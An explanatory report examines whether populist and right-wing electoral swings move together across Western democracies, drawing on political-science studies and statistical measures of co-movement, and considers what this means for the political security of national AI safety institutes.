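# Do populist and right-wing electoral waves move together across Western democracies?

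## What does it mean for elections in different countries to move together?

Commentators often describe recent elections in Western democracies as a populist or right-wing wave, in which similar parties gain votes in one country after another, seemingly from a common cause. Checking that impression requires comparing swings across countries. A swing is the change in a party's or bloc's vote share from one election to the next. Co-movement, or synchronization, is the tendency of swings in different countries to go the same way at the same time.

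Whether elections move together matters for AI safety institutions, the public bodies in several democracies that test advanced AI systems or study and reduce their risks. Governments fund these institutions and decide what they work on, so a change of government can end or transform one. Spreading the institutions over many countries protects against this danger, but less so if hostile governments, meaning ones that would close, defund or redirect their AI safety institution, tend to come to power around the same time.

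The international network of these bodies has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). Counterparts of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) include the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). The American body, originally the AI Safety Institute, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Germany decided on June 8, 2026, to set up its own institute (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026)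 and launched it at the end of August (Rhein-Zeitung, *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*, 2026).

It is easy to tell when a government has closed or defunded such a body but harder to tell when it has redirected one, as the American case shows. CAISSI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press story that PBS News ran as *AP sources* (2026). The ABC News version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), adds that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Yet in late October Scale AI released a 600-question test of how AI models handle risky chemistry, built under a partnership with CAISSI, and FedScoop reports that the government chose the subject. A body can lose some of its independence and still do technical safety work,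 so any count of hostile governments depends on whether it includes such cases.

### Populist, right-wing, deregulatory

Populism is the view that politics is a struggle between a pure people and a corrupt elite. It has no fixed place on the left-right scale. *The transnational diffusion of populism* (Slocum, 2017), an essay for the Barcelona think tank CIDOB, traces left-wing and right-wing populist movements to the same resentments, including anger that hardly any financial executives faced legal sanctions after the 2008 crisis.

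The populist right combines populism with nativism (roughly, the belief that a country belongs to its native group and that outsiders threaten it) and a strict view of law and order. National Rally in France and the AfD in Germany are the standard examples. The mainstream right consists of established conservative, Christian democratic and market-liberal parties. Each is a party family, a set of parties in different countries that share an ideology. A deregulatory shift, by contrast, is a change in government policy towards fewer or weaker rules for business.

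People often treat gains in votes, control of government and changes in policy as the same thing, which can lead to badly wrong conclusions. In Germany's 2025 election, the AfD doubled its share to about 21 percent but stayed in opposition. The Christian Democrats, who belong to the mainstream right, came first and formed a government with the center-left Social Democrats. Measured by votes, this was a clear swing to the right. The following year, that government's National Security Council decided to create the German AI safety institution. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) notes that the issue had gained attention during a public debate about the potential use of an AI model, Claude Mythos, in cyberattacks on the country's financial system. A forecast that AI safety institutions were in danger because the right was gaining votes would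 have been wrong here.

Votes can also move between the two right-wing families. If a populist-right party takes five points from the conservatives, the populist right has a swing of +5 and the right as a whole has a swing of zero. A researcher who follows the populist right will record a surge, while one who follows the left-right balance will record no change. The United States is harder to measure because a populist movement there took over an established party from within, so it has no separate vote share.

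A third source of confusion is the anti-incumbent swing, a loss of votes by whichever parties govern, whatever their ideology. Suppose voters in many countries are angry about prices and punish whoever is in office. If most governments are center-left, the result looks like a right-wing wave. If voters are still angry four years later, when the right is in office, the result looks like a left-wing wave. Elections move together in both cases, but not because of ideology, and the same swing would remove hostile governments as readily as it elects them.

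### Four things a "wave" can be

Even with the parties sorted out, the word "wave" still covers several different claims.

Moving together can mean a shared long-run rise. The populist right is stronger in most countries than it was a generation ago, and slow causes could account for that. Slocum points to decades of stagnant real wages in much of the developed world. The rise need not happen everywhere at the same time, so support may have grown in one country in the 1990s and in another since 2015.

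Moving together can mean that electoral swings are synchronized, which is co-movement in the strict sense. Germany, France and Sweden move together in this sense if the populist right gains in the same years in all three and also falls back in the same years. They only share a trend if it rises continually in all three, but at different rates.

It can mean that similar parties hold office at the same time. Whether votes lead to office depends on electoral systems and coalition bargaining, which vary enormously between countries. In 2024 Reform UK won 14 percent of the British vote and five seats out of 650. The Dutch Party for Freedom won about 23 percent in 2023 and became the largest party in a governing coalition. Two countries can also have like-minded governments for long stretches even though their swings came years apart, because a government that wins a four-year term in 2024 overlaps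 for two years with one elected in 2026.

Finally, it can mean that governments adopt similar policies, whether or not similar parties are in charge. The renaming of AI safety institutions is a small example. In February 2025, Britain's center-left Labour government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of its institute. That June, the Trump administration also dropped "Safety" when the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the U.S. institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name later changed to CAISSI. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* later announced that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new names may change little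 about the work, but a researcher who looked only at party families would have missed this pattern among governments with quite different politics.

What governments do ultimately matters most for the safety of institutions, and votes are an early and rather noisy signal of it. Most research on co-movement studies vote swings because votes are the best-documented part of the process, with results going back more than a century.

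Slocum's essay mixes these meanings. Slocum finds it implausible that the simultaneity of "the Brexit, Trump, Le Pen and Wilders phenomena" is pure coincidence. That may be right, but these are four different kinds of event. Brexit was a referendum, with no party on the ballot. Donald Trump won a presidency. Marine Le Pen lost the 2017 French presidential election, and Geert Wilders's party came a distant second in that year's Dutch election, with more votes than in 2012 but fewer than in 2010. Only Trump's win counts under the office-holding meaning. Testing for synchronized swings would require comparing the vote changes with those in other years, including years when nobody spoke of a wave.

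### How to measure co-movement

Political scientists first measured electoral waves within single countries. If a party gains three points nationally and about three points in every district, they call this a uniform swing and read it as a sign that voters across the country respond to the same issues. *Uniformity* (2015), a chapter in Daniele Caramani's history *The Europeanization of Politics*, applies this test to Europe as a whole for elections from 1848 to 2012, using countries instead of districts and party families instead of parties.

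The simplest statistic for the purpose is the correlation, written ρ, a number from −1 to 1 that says how closely two quantities vary together. Everything depends on which quantities one correlates. Take two invented countries that hold five elections on the same dates, with these vote shares for the populist right:

| Election | Share in A (%) | Swing in A | Share in B (%) | Swing in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
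| 1 | 5 | | 4 | |
| 2 | 9 | +4 | 6 | +2 |
| 3 | 11 | +2 | 12 | +6 |
| 4 | 17 | +6 | 14 | +2 |
| 5 | 19 | +2 | 20 | +6 |

The levels rise from 5 to 19 in A and from 4 to 20 in B, and they correlate at 0.95. On a chart, the two lines would climb together and look like a wave. But the swings correlate at −0.90. A's average swing is 3.5 points, and its four swings differ from that average by +0.5, −1.5, +2.5 and −1.5. B's average is 4, and its differences are −2, +2, −2 and +2. The products of each pair of differences are −1, −3, −5 and −3, which sum to −12. Dividing by 13.3, which scales the result to lie between −1 and 1, gives −0.90. The correlation is negative because whenever the populist right gains more than its average in A, it gains less than its average in B.

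A shared trend is not synchronization. Any two series that rise over the same period are highly correlated in levels, even if they are unrelated. For example, the populist-right share in country A would also correlate with the number of smartphones in country B.

The populist right gained in both countries at all four elections, so by a simple count the two countries moved in the same direction every time. The correlation leaves this out because it compares each swing with that country's own average. Which figure matters depends on the use. A steady rise in both countries puts both AI safety institutions at growing risk over the years, but it doesn't give a reason to expect trouble in A and B at the same time.

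A handful of elections also provides very little data. In a country that votes every four years, five elections span sixteen years and yield only four swings. With four pairs of numbers, two unrelated series would show a correlation of 0.90 or stronger, positive or negative, about one time in ten. Studies address this by pooling many countries over many decades, but this assumes that co-movement in 1920 was the same kind of thing as co-movement in 2020.

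With more than two countries, one can instead measure how much of the change is common to all of them. This is done by averaging the countries' swings at each date and calculating how much of the total variation in swings these averages account for. In the example, the average swings are nearly constant, at 3, 4, 4 and 4 points, and account for about 5.5 percent of the variation. The same calculation using levels gives over 96 percent.

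Such shares need a benchmark because they are above zero even when countries' swings are unrelated. If N countries have equally variable swings and every pair has correlation ρ, the common share is (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. When ρ is zero, the share is 1/N, or half for two countries and 5 percent for twenty. With ten countries and a modest ρ of 0.2, it is 28 percent, compared with 10 percent if the countries were unrelated. A finding that "a quarter of electoral change is common to all countries" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many countries were included.

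Countries may also differ in how strongly they respond to the same event. Jiao, Yao and Thill (2026), in *The Geographic Moran Effect*, propose a measure that allows for this and apply it to county results in American presidential elections from 2008 to 2024. They first subtract each place's average and each year's average. They then find the single pattern over time that explains the most remaining variation when it is multiplied by a number chosen for each place. This number is the place's sensitivity to the pattern, and it can be negative. Their measure is the share of the remaining variation that the pattern explains. To test whether this share could be due to chance, they shuffle the order of the years separately for each place, recompute the share, and repeat this many times. If the shuffled data rarely produce a share as large as the real data do, chance is an unlikely explanation.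 They also require that the places' sensitivities form a spatial pattern.

Because the measure subtracts each year's average, it cannot detect a uniform swing. If every country moved three points to the right in the same year, it would register nothing. It detects unequal responses to a shared force, so one would also have to report the yearly averages. The measure also needs swings rather than levels as input. With levels, countries whose trends differ only in steepness will produce a strong "common" pattern. Shuffling the data destroys that pattern, which makes the result look significant.

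### Elections on different dates

Unlike the invented countries, real countries vote on different dates. The United States elects a president every four years in November, France every five years in spring, and a British prime minister can choose the date of a general election within a five-year limit. These staggered dates can make a common shock look like one country imitating another. Suppose a jump in energy prices in 2022 turns voters in two countries against their governments in the same month. If one country votes that autumn and the other in 2024, the election results will show the two reactions two years apart, and it will look as if the second country had followed the first.

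Researchers can group elections into periods of several years, but this blurs the timing they want to study. They can also draw a straight line between one election and the next, but then they assume a smooth change that nobody observed. Elections to the European Parliament help somewhat, since all member states hold them within the same few days. But they happen only every five years and don't cover the United States or, since Brexit, Britain. They also attract many protest votes because no national government is at stake.

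Polls fill the gaps between elections better. A researcher can start from the last election result, follow the monthly polling average until the next one, and compare countries month by month. But in a poll of 1,000 people, a party with 15 percent support has a standard sampling error of about 1.1 points, and the difference between two such polls has one of 1.6. If true support typically moves by one point a month, then with one such poll a month, most of the measured movement is sampling error, and a true correlation of 0.5 between two countries shrinks to about 0.14. Averaging ten polls a month raises the measured correlation to 0.4. Averaging does not reduce errors that all pollsters share, for instance if supporters of the populist right decline to answer. If such errors grow and shrink in several countries at once, they could make those countries appear to move together when they don't.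 Respondents can also punish the government between elections without consequences, so polls probably overstate anti-incumbent swings, and it makes sense to check any pattern in them against actual results.

### Possible causes, and why outcomes alone cannot separate them

If swings do move together, several different processes could be responsible. A common shock is an event that hits many countries at once, such as a financial crisis or a jump in energy prices. Diffusion occurs when an event or choice in one country makes a similar one more likely in another, as when a party leader borrows a slogan that won abroad. Transnational networks involve deliberate help across borders. Slocum gives examples of each from the years before 2017: the Great Recession and the flow of refugees from Syria as shocks, politicians learning from populist success elsewhere as diffusion, and Russian financing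 of France's Front National (now National Rally) as deliberate help.

Slocum also describes backlash, the opposite of imitation, in which parties or voters move away from what they see abroad. He thinks Trump's victory in November 2016 almost certainly contributed to the defeat of Norbert Hofer, the Freedom Party's candidate, in the Austrian presidential election a month later. He offers no data for this, and one election cannot settle it. Still, the possibility matters because backlash would make countries move apart, which would make spreading institutions across them more useful.

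The reasons elections move together have different implications for where to put an AI safety institution. If shared shocks are the main cause, two countries that depend on the same imported gas share a political risk even if their parties have no contact. If the main cause is imitation and networks, the risk is shared among countries linked by language, media and friendly relations between parties.

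The difficulty of telling the causes apart is known as Galton's problem. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage customs in several hundred societies and argued that because certain customs occurred together, one led to the other. The statistician Francis Galton asked how many of these societies had copied their customs from a common source. If many had, Tylor had far fewer independent cases than societies. Similarly, if the populist right gains in twenty countries after a financial crisis, each country may have reacted separately to the crisis, or one may have reacted and the other nineteen copied it. The vote shares could be identical in either case.

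Ecologists met the problem in animal populations. Populations of the same species often rise and fall together over great distances, and the natural guess is that animals wander from one to another. The statistician Patrick Moran showed in 1953 that no animal needs to move. In the two-population version that Jiao and colleagues set out, the size of each population next year depends on its size this year plus a disturbance, such as a hard winter:

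N₁(t+1) = f(N₁(t)) + ε₁(t)
N₂(t+1) = f(N₂(t)) + ε₂(t)

Here N is the size of the population, f is the rule by which it renews itself, and ε is the disturbance. Neither equation includes the other population, so neither population affects the other. If both follow the same linear rule f, the correlation between the populations equals the correlation between the disturbances, which is known as the Moran effect. For example, if the weather in the two places correlates at 0.6, the populations will too. If N is instead a vote share and ε is a change in prices, two electorates that have no influence on each other will move together to the same degree as their prices.

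Jiao and colleagues extend the idea by giving each place its own sensitivity to the shared force, and the sensitivity can be negative. This makes even the correlation of −0.90 between the invented countries A and B ambiguous. Voters in each country could be reacting against the other's results, or one shock could be pushing the two countries in opposite directions without voters in either paying attention to the other.

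Ecologists list three main sources of synchrony: animals that disperse between populations, shared weather, and predators or competitors that range over several populations. The political sources are similar, with diffusion corresponding to dispersal, common shocks to weather, and networks to predators. Jiao and colleagues point out that finding a component common to all places does not establish that an outside force produced it, and the same caution applies to elections. The chapter *Uniformity* also leaves the cause open, treating a European wave as a possible sign of shared issues, of similar influences on the vote, or of similar structural change.

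The usual statistical tool for detecting diffusion is the spatial lag model, a regression that tests whether outcomes in one country depend on earlier outcomes in other countries. Because it uses timing, it improves on a simple correlation. But a country's results will also appear to depend on its neighbor's if a shock reached the neighbor a year earlier, or if the neighbor simply happened to vote first. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs information beyond vote shares about how exposed each country was to the shock, or whether party leaders actually met, borrowed from or paid one another. Ecologists can also study islands that the animals cannot leave, but Western countries are not isolated from one another in that way. The refugee arrivals of 2015 confronted many European countries in the same months, while their parties and voters could watch on the news how the others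 were responding.

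## How closely have left and right votes moved together in the past?

Long before the populist right became a major force, political scientists were debating whether left and right votes move together across countries. Most of their evidence comes from Western Europe between the 1950s and the 2000s. It suggests that votes move together, partly because of the economy, but that most electoral change has been national.

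In an early study, Viggo Høst and Martin Paldam looked for an international element in the votes of 17 OECD countries from 1948 to 1985. Fortunato, Williams and Juhl (2024), in *The Economic Roots of Cross-National Similarity in Voter Preferences*, cite them as doubting that voting behavior correlates across countries. Kayser (2009) wrote in *Partisan Waves* that pundits had often said swings abroad predict results at home, but that no scholar had ever found such a pattern. Kayser then presented evidence supporting the pundits.

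### Luxury parties and the business cycle

Kayser used Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, to track voting intentions in eight European countries twice a year. This avoids most of the problems caused by countries holding elections at different times. Support for what Kayser calls luxury parties rose and fell together across the eight countries, along with the business cycle.

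A luxury good is something people buy more of as they get richer, such as caviar, opera or charity, the examples in Kayser and Grafström's *The Luxury Goods Vote* (2016). Similarly, a luxury party is one that voters support more readily in good times. In Kayser's 2009 article, these are the parties that favor higher public spending and taxes, mostly on the left. In a slump, voters feel less able to afford such programs and support these parties less. If the slump hits several countries at once, the left loses support in all of them.

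An obvious objection is that people want more unemployment insurance in a slump, not less. Kayser and Grafström accept this and narrow the definition to policies in areas such as environmental protection, foreign aid, minority rights and the arts. In a survey on 17 areas of government spending, they found that support for these policies dropped markedly in a downturn, while support for basic welfare programs rose.

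The same study also used survey answers from 14,328 voters in 12 elections between 1996 and 2002. When voters rated the economy one step worse on a five-point scale, they were about 1.6 percentage points less likely to vote for the leading government party if they saw it as extremely right-wing, and nearly 5 points less likely if they saw it as extremely left-wing. So voters punish any government for a bad economy, but they punish left governments more. Only this extra punishment contributes to a left-right wave, because the rest affects incumbents on both sides.

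Kayser's 2009 article also separates unemployment into a domestic and an international component, both of which strongly predict shifts in vote intention. A rise in unemployment that many countries share moves votes in all of them, while a rise confined to one country moves votes only there and makes its elections less like those elsewhere.

Unemployment can therefore matter a great deal in every country and still produce little co-movement. Suppose the swing V in each country depends on the change in unemployment U and on other influences e, which are unrelated to unemployment and to events abroad:

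V₁ = bU₁ + e₁
V₂ = bU₂ + e₂

The correlation between the two swings is then R² × ρ(U), where R² is the share of the variation in swings that unemployment explains and ρ(U) is the correlation between the two countries' unemployment changes. With invented values of 0.3 for R² and 0.6 for ρ(U), the swings would correlate at only 0.18. A stronger correlation would require the countries to share some of the other influences too.

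Election results support the theory less than polls do. Markussen's *How The Left Prospers From Prosperity* examined 223 parliamentary elections in 20 OECD countries from 1960 to 1995. Faster growth accompanied a shift to the left until the mid-1980s, but the relationship seems to have reversed afterwards. The effect of unemployment was unclear. Besides protest answers, Markussen sees another problem with polls taken between elections. Left-wing governments tend to raise spending in the years after they win, so a popular left and a growing economy may appear together even if voters aren't reacting to growth.

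The reversal that Markussen found is a bigger problem for forecasting elections than for the idea that they move together. If growth pushes voters left everywhere in one decade and right everywhere in the next, elections are synchronized in both decades. In the formula above, changing the sign of b doesn't change R². But someone who expects a recession next year can't infer a right-wing wave from it without knowing which relationship currently holds.

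### Was it ideology or incumbency?

A common swing across countries might have little to do with left and right, since voters punish whoever governs. Wallach (1984) made this argument about the 1950s to the 1970s in *Dominant Parties, Economic Trends and West European Election Behavior*. The study followed each country's dominant party, the one that most consistently came first or held power. These were social democratic or labor parties in Scandinavia and conservative or Christian democratic parties in most of the other countries. Wallach found that dominant parties gained in the late 1950s, lost in the early 1960s and recovered later in the decade, whatever their ideology. Their smaller rivals showed no common pattern.

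Wallach proposes growth in disposable income as the explanation. In West Germany, income per person rose by $243 in the two years before the 1965 election, when the Christian Democrats gained, and by only $87 in the two years after it. In the two years before the 1969 election, it rose by $154 and then $242, both well above the decade's average yearly increase of $115, but the party lost ground. Wallach explains such cases with another rule, that a dominant party can lose votes because of a single weak year out of the previous three. Wallach chose these flexible rules after looking at the results, so a good fit is not very strong evidence for the explanation.

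Wallach's vote shares can show how strong the common movement was. The table gives the change in each dominant party's share over four-year periods, in percentage points. For years between elections, Wallach assumed that the share changed by the same amount each year.

| Dominant party | 1953–57 | 1957–61 | 1961–65 | 1965–69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, People's Party | +4.1 | −0.4 | +2.6 | −2.0 |
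| Ireland, Fianna Fáil | +3.9 | −4.5 | +3.9 | −2.0 |
| Italy, Christian Democrats | +1.8 | −2.0 | −1.3 | +0.4 |
| Luxembourg, Christian Socialists | −0.3 | −3.6 | −1.7 | +0.4 |
| West Germany, Christian Democrats | +5.0 | −4.9 | +2.3 | −1.5 |
| United Kingdom, Conservatives | +2.4 | −2.5 | −4.4 | +2.7 |
| Denmark, Social Democrats | −1.9 | +2.6 | −1.9 | −4.9 |
| Norway, Labour | +1.6 | −1.5 | −3.7 | +3.4 |
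| Sweden, Social Democrats | −0.2 | +2.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Average | +1.8 | −1.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

After subtracting each party's own average change, the period averages account for 22 percent of the remaining variation. Starting the periods in 1950, 1951 or 1952 instead gives 19 to 21 percent. Nine unrelated countries would give about 11 percent, so the average correlation between countries was only about 0.1. With so few periods, unrelated countries would produce a share this large more than one time in ten. Wallach had also set aside Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland because their dominant parties had different histories, so these nine are the countries that fit the pattern.

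The same numbers don't rule out an ideological wave either, although Wallach thought they did. Reversing the signs for the three Scandinavian parties makes a plus mean, roughly, a gain for the right. The common share is then between 18 and 35 percent, depending on the starting year, so the fit is about as good as with the original signs, or better. The test is still crude, because a dominant party can grow by taking votes from its own side, as the German Christian Democrats did in the 1950s when they absorbed much of the vote of smaller parties on the right.

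The evidence for an ideological component is better for a more recent period. Kayser and Grafström found that in 21 elections between 2008 and 2011, the median left-wing governing party lost 6.2 percent of the vote, while the median right-wing one lost less than 1 percent. If voters had only been punishing incumbents, both should have lost about the same.

### When the parties move instead of the voters

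Vote shares don't show whether the parties themselves have moved left or right. If every party in a country moves to the right and nobody changes their vote, the results stay the same. Kim and Fording (1998), in *Voter ideology in western democracies, 1946–1989*, tried to capture these shifts by combining election results with party manifestos for 15 countries. Researchers had already scored the manifestos by how many left-wing and right-wing policies they contained. Kim and Fording used these scores to place the parties on a left-right scale and estimated the position of the median voter, the one with half the electorate on either side.

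Take three invented parties at −20, 0 and +30, where higher numbers are further right, with 40, 25 and 35 percent of the vote. If people vote for the nearest party, the middle party's voters lie between −10 and +15, the halfway points to its neighbors. The median voter is among them, and the estimate is

M = L + W × (50 − C)/F

where L is the left edge of that interval (−10), W its width (25), C the vote share of the parties to the left (40) and F the middle party's own share (25). This gives M = −10 + 25 × 10/25 = 0.

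Now suppose a more right-wing manifesto moves the middle party to +10, and every party wins the same share as before. The middle party's interval now runs from −5 to +20, and the median voter moves to +5. On Kim and Fording's measure, the country has shifted five points to the right. That is reasonable if voters noticed the new manifesto and approved of it, but not if they kept voting for the party out of habit.

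With this measure, Kim and Fording found common trends across Western democracies, which Fortunato and colleagues summarize as a shift of the median voter to the left in the 1960s and to the right in the 1980s. These shifts took about a decade, much longer than the half-yearly changes in Kayser's polls. They may also have come mainly from politicians. Markussen used several versions of the measure, some with fixed party positions and some with moving ones, and concluded that parties changing their policies caused more of the fluctuation than voters changing parties. This could matter as much for regulation as a swing in votes, since a conservative party that adopts a new program can change policy without gaining seats.

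The two political scientists later used the measure to study what moved voters left or right in 13 democracies from 1952 to 1989. Inflation had the clearest domestic effect, but its direction depended on whether the left or the right was in office. A burst of inflation could push voters in opposite directions in two countries if one had a left government and the other a right one. They also found that the level of East-West tension during the Cold War had an influence, and that voters tended to follow ideological shifts in neighboring countries, especially in small countries with large neighbors. The neighbor effect looks like diffusion, although neighbors also tend to experience the same shocks.

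### Waves across a whole continent

Caramani (2015) assembled the longest record, covering thirty countries and 150 years, for *The Europeanization of Politics*. He concludes that European electorates have gone through parallel waves of change, and that ideology, above all the division between left and right, structures the European party system more than territory does. Fortunato and colleagues cite research showing that support for social democratic parties changes in a correlated way across countries. A party family can rise across Europe over a generation even if its results in any particular year depend mostly on domestic affairs.

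In *Uniformity*, Caramani also asks whether the waves since the 1970s, when many voters' old party loyalties weakened, have run along the left-right axis or along other lines of conflict instead. A study of left and right blocs could miss waves that ran along other lines.

Caramani had earlier been much more doubtful about a European electorate. *The formation of a european electorate* (Caramani, 2004) compared electoral volatility in national elections over three decades with volatility in European Parliament elections from 1979 to 2004. Volatility is usually calculated as half the sum of the absolute changes in all parties' vote shares. Caramani found that people voted much the same way in both kinds of election, took this as a sign that national issues and parties still dominated, and argued that European politics was unlikely to merge as regional politics had merged into national politics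 in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. *Is There a European Electorate and What Does It Look Like?* (Caramani, 2006) used a similar design for 1976 to 2004.

The 2015 book treats the similarity between national and European votes as one sign that electoral politics has become more European. The evidence fits both this reading and a national one, because it compares each country only with itself. Suppose the left gains five points in France and in Germany, in both national and European elections. The two kinds of election match within each country, and the countries move together. If the left instead gains five points in France and loses five in Germany, again in both kinds of election, the two kinds match just as well within each country, but the countries move in opposite directions. So the similarity that Caramani found in 2004 doesn't show how much of the change in votes was national.

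Volatility is also a poor guide to waves when researchers do compare countries, because it doesn't show which way votes moved. Viola (2018), in *Towards a Distinct European Electorate?*, uses volatility data to find parallel waves of change in all EU member states over 35 years. But volatility is five whether five percent of voters move from left to right or from right to left. High volatility in many countries at once may therefore be a sign of shared discontent even if votes aren't moving in the same direction.

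Fortunato and colleagues measure how similar voters' preferences are across countries. They use Eurobarometer data from 30 European democracies between 1976 and 2022 and compare the whole distribution of preferences in each pair of countries, not just the average. Similarity has increased over time. It tends to be greater between countries that produce similar things, have industries that depend on each other, or share membership in the EU or the euro. In their example of interdependence, Portuguese workers assemble a product from German parts, so a cheaper Chinese version threatens jobs in both countries, even though the workers do different things.

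However, electorates can become more similar without moving in the same direction, as when a left-leaning electorate moves right and a right-leaning one moves left. Once they have converged, the same events may well affect them in the same way, but that needs separate evidence.

### Elections that fall in the same boom

Where governments can choose the election date, the timing depends on the economy. Kayser (2006), in *Trade and the Timing of Elections*, found that governments take advantage of export booms much as they do general booms, especially later in their terms. Because booms cross borders through trade, elections tend to cluster during international expansions. Election cycles have also become more correlated over time, most of all in Europe.

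If governments call elections when times are good, too few elections are held in bad times, and studies based on election results may underestimate how much voters move together in a slump. Kayser's half-yearly polls don't have this problem, which may be one reason they show a link with unemployment that Markussen's election data do not.

Clustered elections can also bring changes of government closer together, even if the votes are unrelated. Suppose two countries vote every four years, and each has an even chance of replacing its government at each election. If they vote in the same year, there is a one in four chance that both governments are replaced that year, which can't happen if they vote two years apart. The effect on AI safety institutions is probably smaller than this suggests, because booms are also when incumbents are most likely to stay in power, and some important elections,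 such as American presidential elections, have fixed dates.

### What the older evidence says about today

The correlation of about 0.1 from Wallach's data is a rough figure for dominant parties in nine countries before the single market and the euro. Kayser argues that globalization synchronizes business cycles, which in turn synchronizes votes. The growing similarity that Fortunato and colleagues find up to 2022 is consistent with this. If they are right, left and right votes probably move together more closely now than in the 1960s, at least within Europe.

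There is less evidence for countries outside Europe. Markussen's election data and Kim and Fording's manifesto data include countries on other continents, but Kayser's polling data and Caramani's data on electoral waves cover only Europe. Most national members of the international network of AI safety institutions, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, are outside Europe. Shared EU rules and a shared currency cannot synchronize these countries' elections with France's or with one another's.

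It is also unclear how the populist right fits into the luxury-party theory. Under Kayser's original definition, some populist-right parties are borderline cases. National Rally, for example, has defended generous pensions. Under the later definition, they are nearly the opposite of luxury parties, because they tend to oppose spending on foreign aid and climate policy. Under that definition, a slump should help them when they are in opposition, or at least hurt them less than the left. Once they are in government, voters would also punish them for a bad economy, as they usually do governing parties.

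None of these studies estimates how closely populist-right swings have correlated across countries since 2015. The figures for left and right blocs are a poor substitute, because votes that move from conservatives to the populist right don't change either bloc's total. The populist right could surge in every country at once while swings between the blocs remained nearly uncorrelated. The economy could also make the blocs swing together even if the populist right rose at quite different times in different countries.

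## Has the populist right risen as one wave?

The populist right has grown in most Western democracies since the 1980s, but there is much less evidence that it gains and loses support everywhere at the same time. It broke through in some countries 35 years earlier than in others, and in 2026 it won in some places while losing in others.

### The size of the rise

Researchers often rely on the PopuList, a list of populist, far-left and far-right parties in Europe based on the judgment of country experts. Far-right parties won about 5 percent of the vote in 1995, 10 percent ten years ago and 23 percent in the latest national elections, according to the 2026 edition, as reported in Morning Star's *Nearly a quarter of voters in Europe support far-right parties, new report*. "Far right" is slightly wider than "populist right", but the difference hardly matters in practice. In *Decomposing the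 Rise of the Populist Radical Right*, Danieli, Gidron and colleagues (2022) found that 99 percent of radical-right supporters in their data backed a party that was also populist.

Kenworthy's *The right-wing populist challenge* (2025) goes back further and includes rich democracies outside Europe, such as Japan and the United States. Bartels's *Democracy Erodes from the Top* (2022) cites a third series, averages by the political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart, that barely change over four decades and seem to contradict the other two series.

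| Average vote share (%) | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s | 2020s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far right, Europe (PopuList) | | 5 (1995) | | 10 (about 2016) | 23 (2026) |
| Populist right, rich democracies (Kenworthy) | 1 | | 5 | | 14 (2020–25) |
| All populists, 32 Western democracies (Norris and Inglehart) | 10.9 | 9.9 | 11.4 | 12.4 | |

The last row covers populists of every kind and ends before the 2020s, so it can't show how the populist right has done recently. Yet people quote this row when they call the rise modest.

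The PopuList's graph of average vote shares also weights countries by population, which gives large countries more influence. In 2024 and 2025, the far right gained about 12 points in Britain, 14 in France and 10 in Germany. These three countries have roughly 40 percent of the population of the 31 countries covered, so their elections alone added about five points to a population-weighted average. With equal weighting, they would have added little more than one point. Equal weighting makes more sense for AI safety institutions, since large and small countries alike usually have one each.

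The Authoritarian Populism Index, from the Swedish free-market think tank Timbro and the European network Epicenter, gives equal weight to each of its 31 countries. Europaportalen's *Populistiska partier når rekordstöd i Europa* (2026) reports that average support for the far right in the index was 21.3 percent in 2025 and 21.2 percent in 2026. Since 2024 the far right has had higher average support than any other party family.

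The index's better-known total, which also includes the far left and some parties that fit neither side, reached a record 32.6 percent in 2026. Europaportalen calculates that Bulgaria accounts for about three quarters of that year's rise in the European average. The new party of former president Rumen Radev won an outright majority there in April, which raised the country's figure from 21.8 to 54.4 percent. Yet the index's author, Andreas Johansson Heinö, describes Radev's party as ideologically close to an established center-left party. Fuchshuber (2026), in *Europa*, advises caution with the index because it lumps together political programs that are hard to reconcile.

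Changes in classification can also look like changes in votes. The previous edition of *The Authoritarian Populism Index* (Johansson Heinö, 2024) put the total at 25.1 percent for 2023 and reported that it had not grown for five years. In the 2026 edition, the total had already reached almost 30 percent in 2019, according to Federalna's *Gotovo trećina evropskih birača podržava autoritarne ili populističke stranke* (2026). The votes cast by 2019 didn't change between editions, so at least part of the difference must come from which parties the index includes.

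### Thirty-five years of breakthroughs

A smoothly rising average can hide very different national histories. One way to compare these histories is by the first national parliamentary election in which a populist-right party won at least 10 percent of the vote. The threshold is arbitrary but the same for every country.

| Country | First result of 10% or more | Party |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1989 | Progress Party |
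| Austria | 1990 | Freedom Party |
| France | 1993 | National Front |
| Netherlands | 2002 | Pim Fortuyn List |
| Sweden | 2014 | Sweden Democrats |
| United Kingdom | 2015 | UK Independence Party |
| Germany | 2017 | AfD |
| Spain | 2019 | Vox |
| Portugal | 2024 | Chega |

These nine dates are compatible with a common push in the 2010s but are not much evidence for one. Four of them fall between 2014 and 2019, and four would land within some five-year period roughly four times in ten even if all nine were scattered at random over 35 years.

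The late cases also broke through under different conditions. Economic misery was not enough to make Spain an early case. Bartels (2025) recounts in *The populist phantom* that unemployment there reached 26 percent during the euro crisis without producing a viable populist party on the right. Vox made its gains in 2019, after economic discontent had eased. Bartels attributes much of its success to the collapse of the conservative People's Party after a chaotic referendum on Catalan independence and a series of corruption convictions. Surveys suggest that Vox voters differed from others mainly in calling themselves conservative, which had long predicted support for the People's Party as well.

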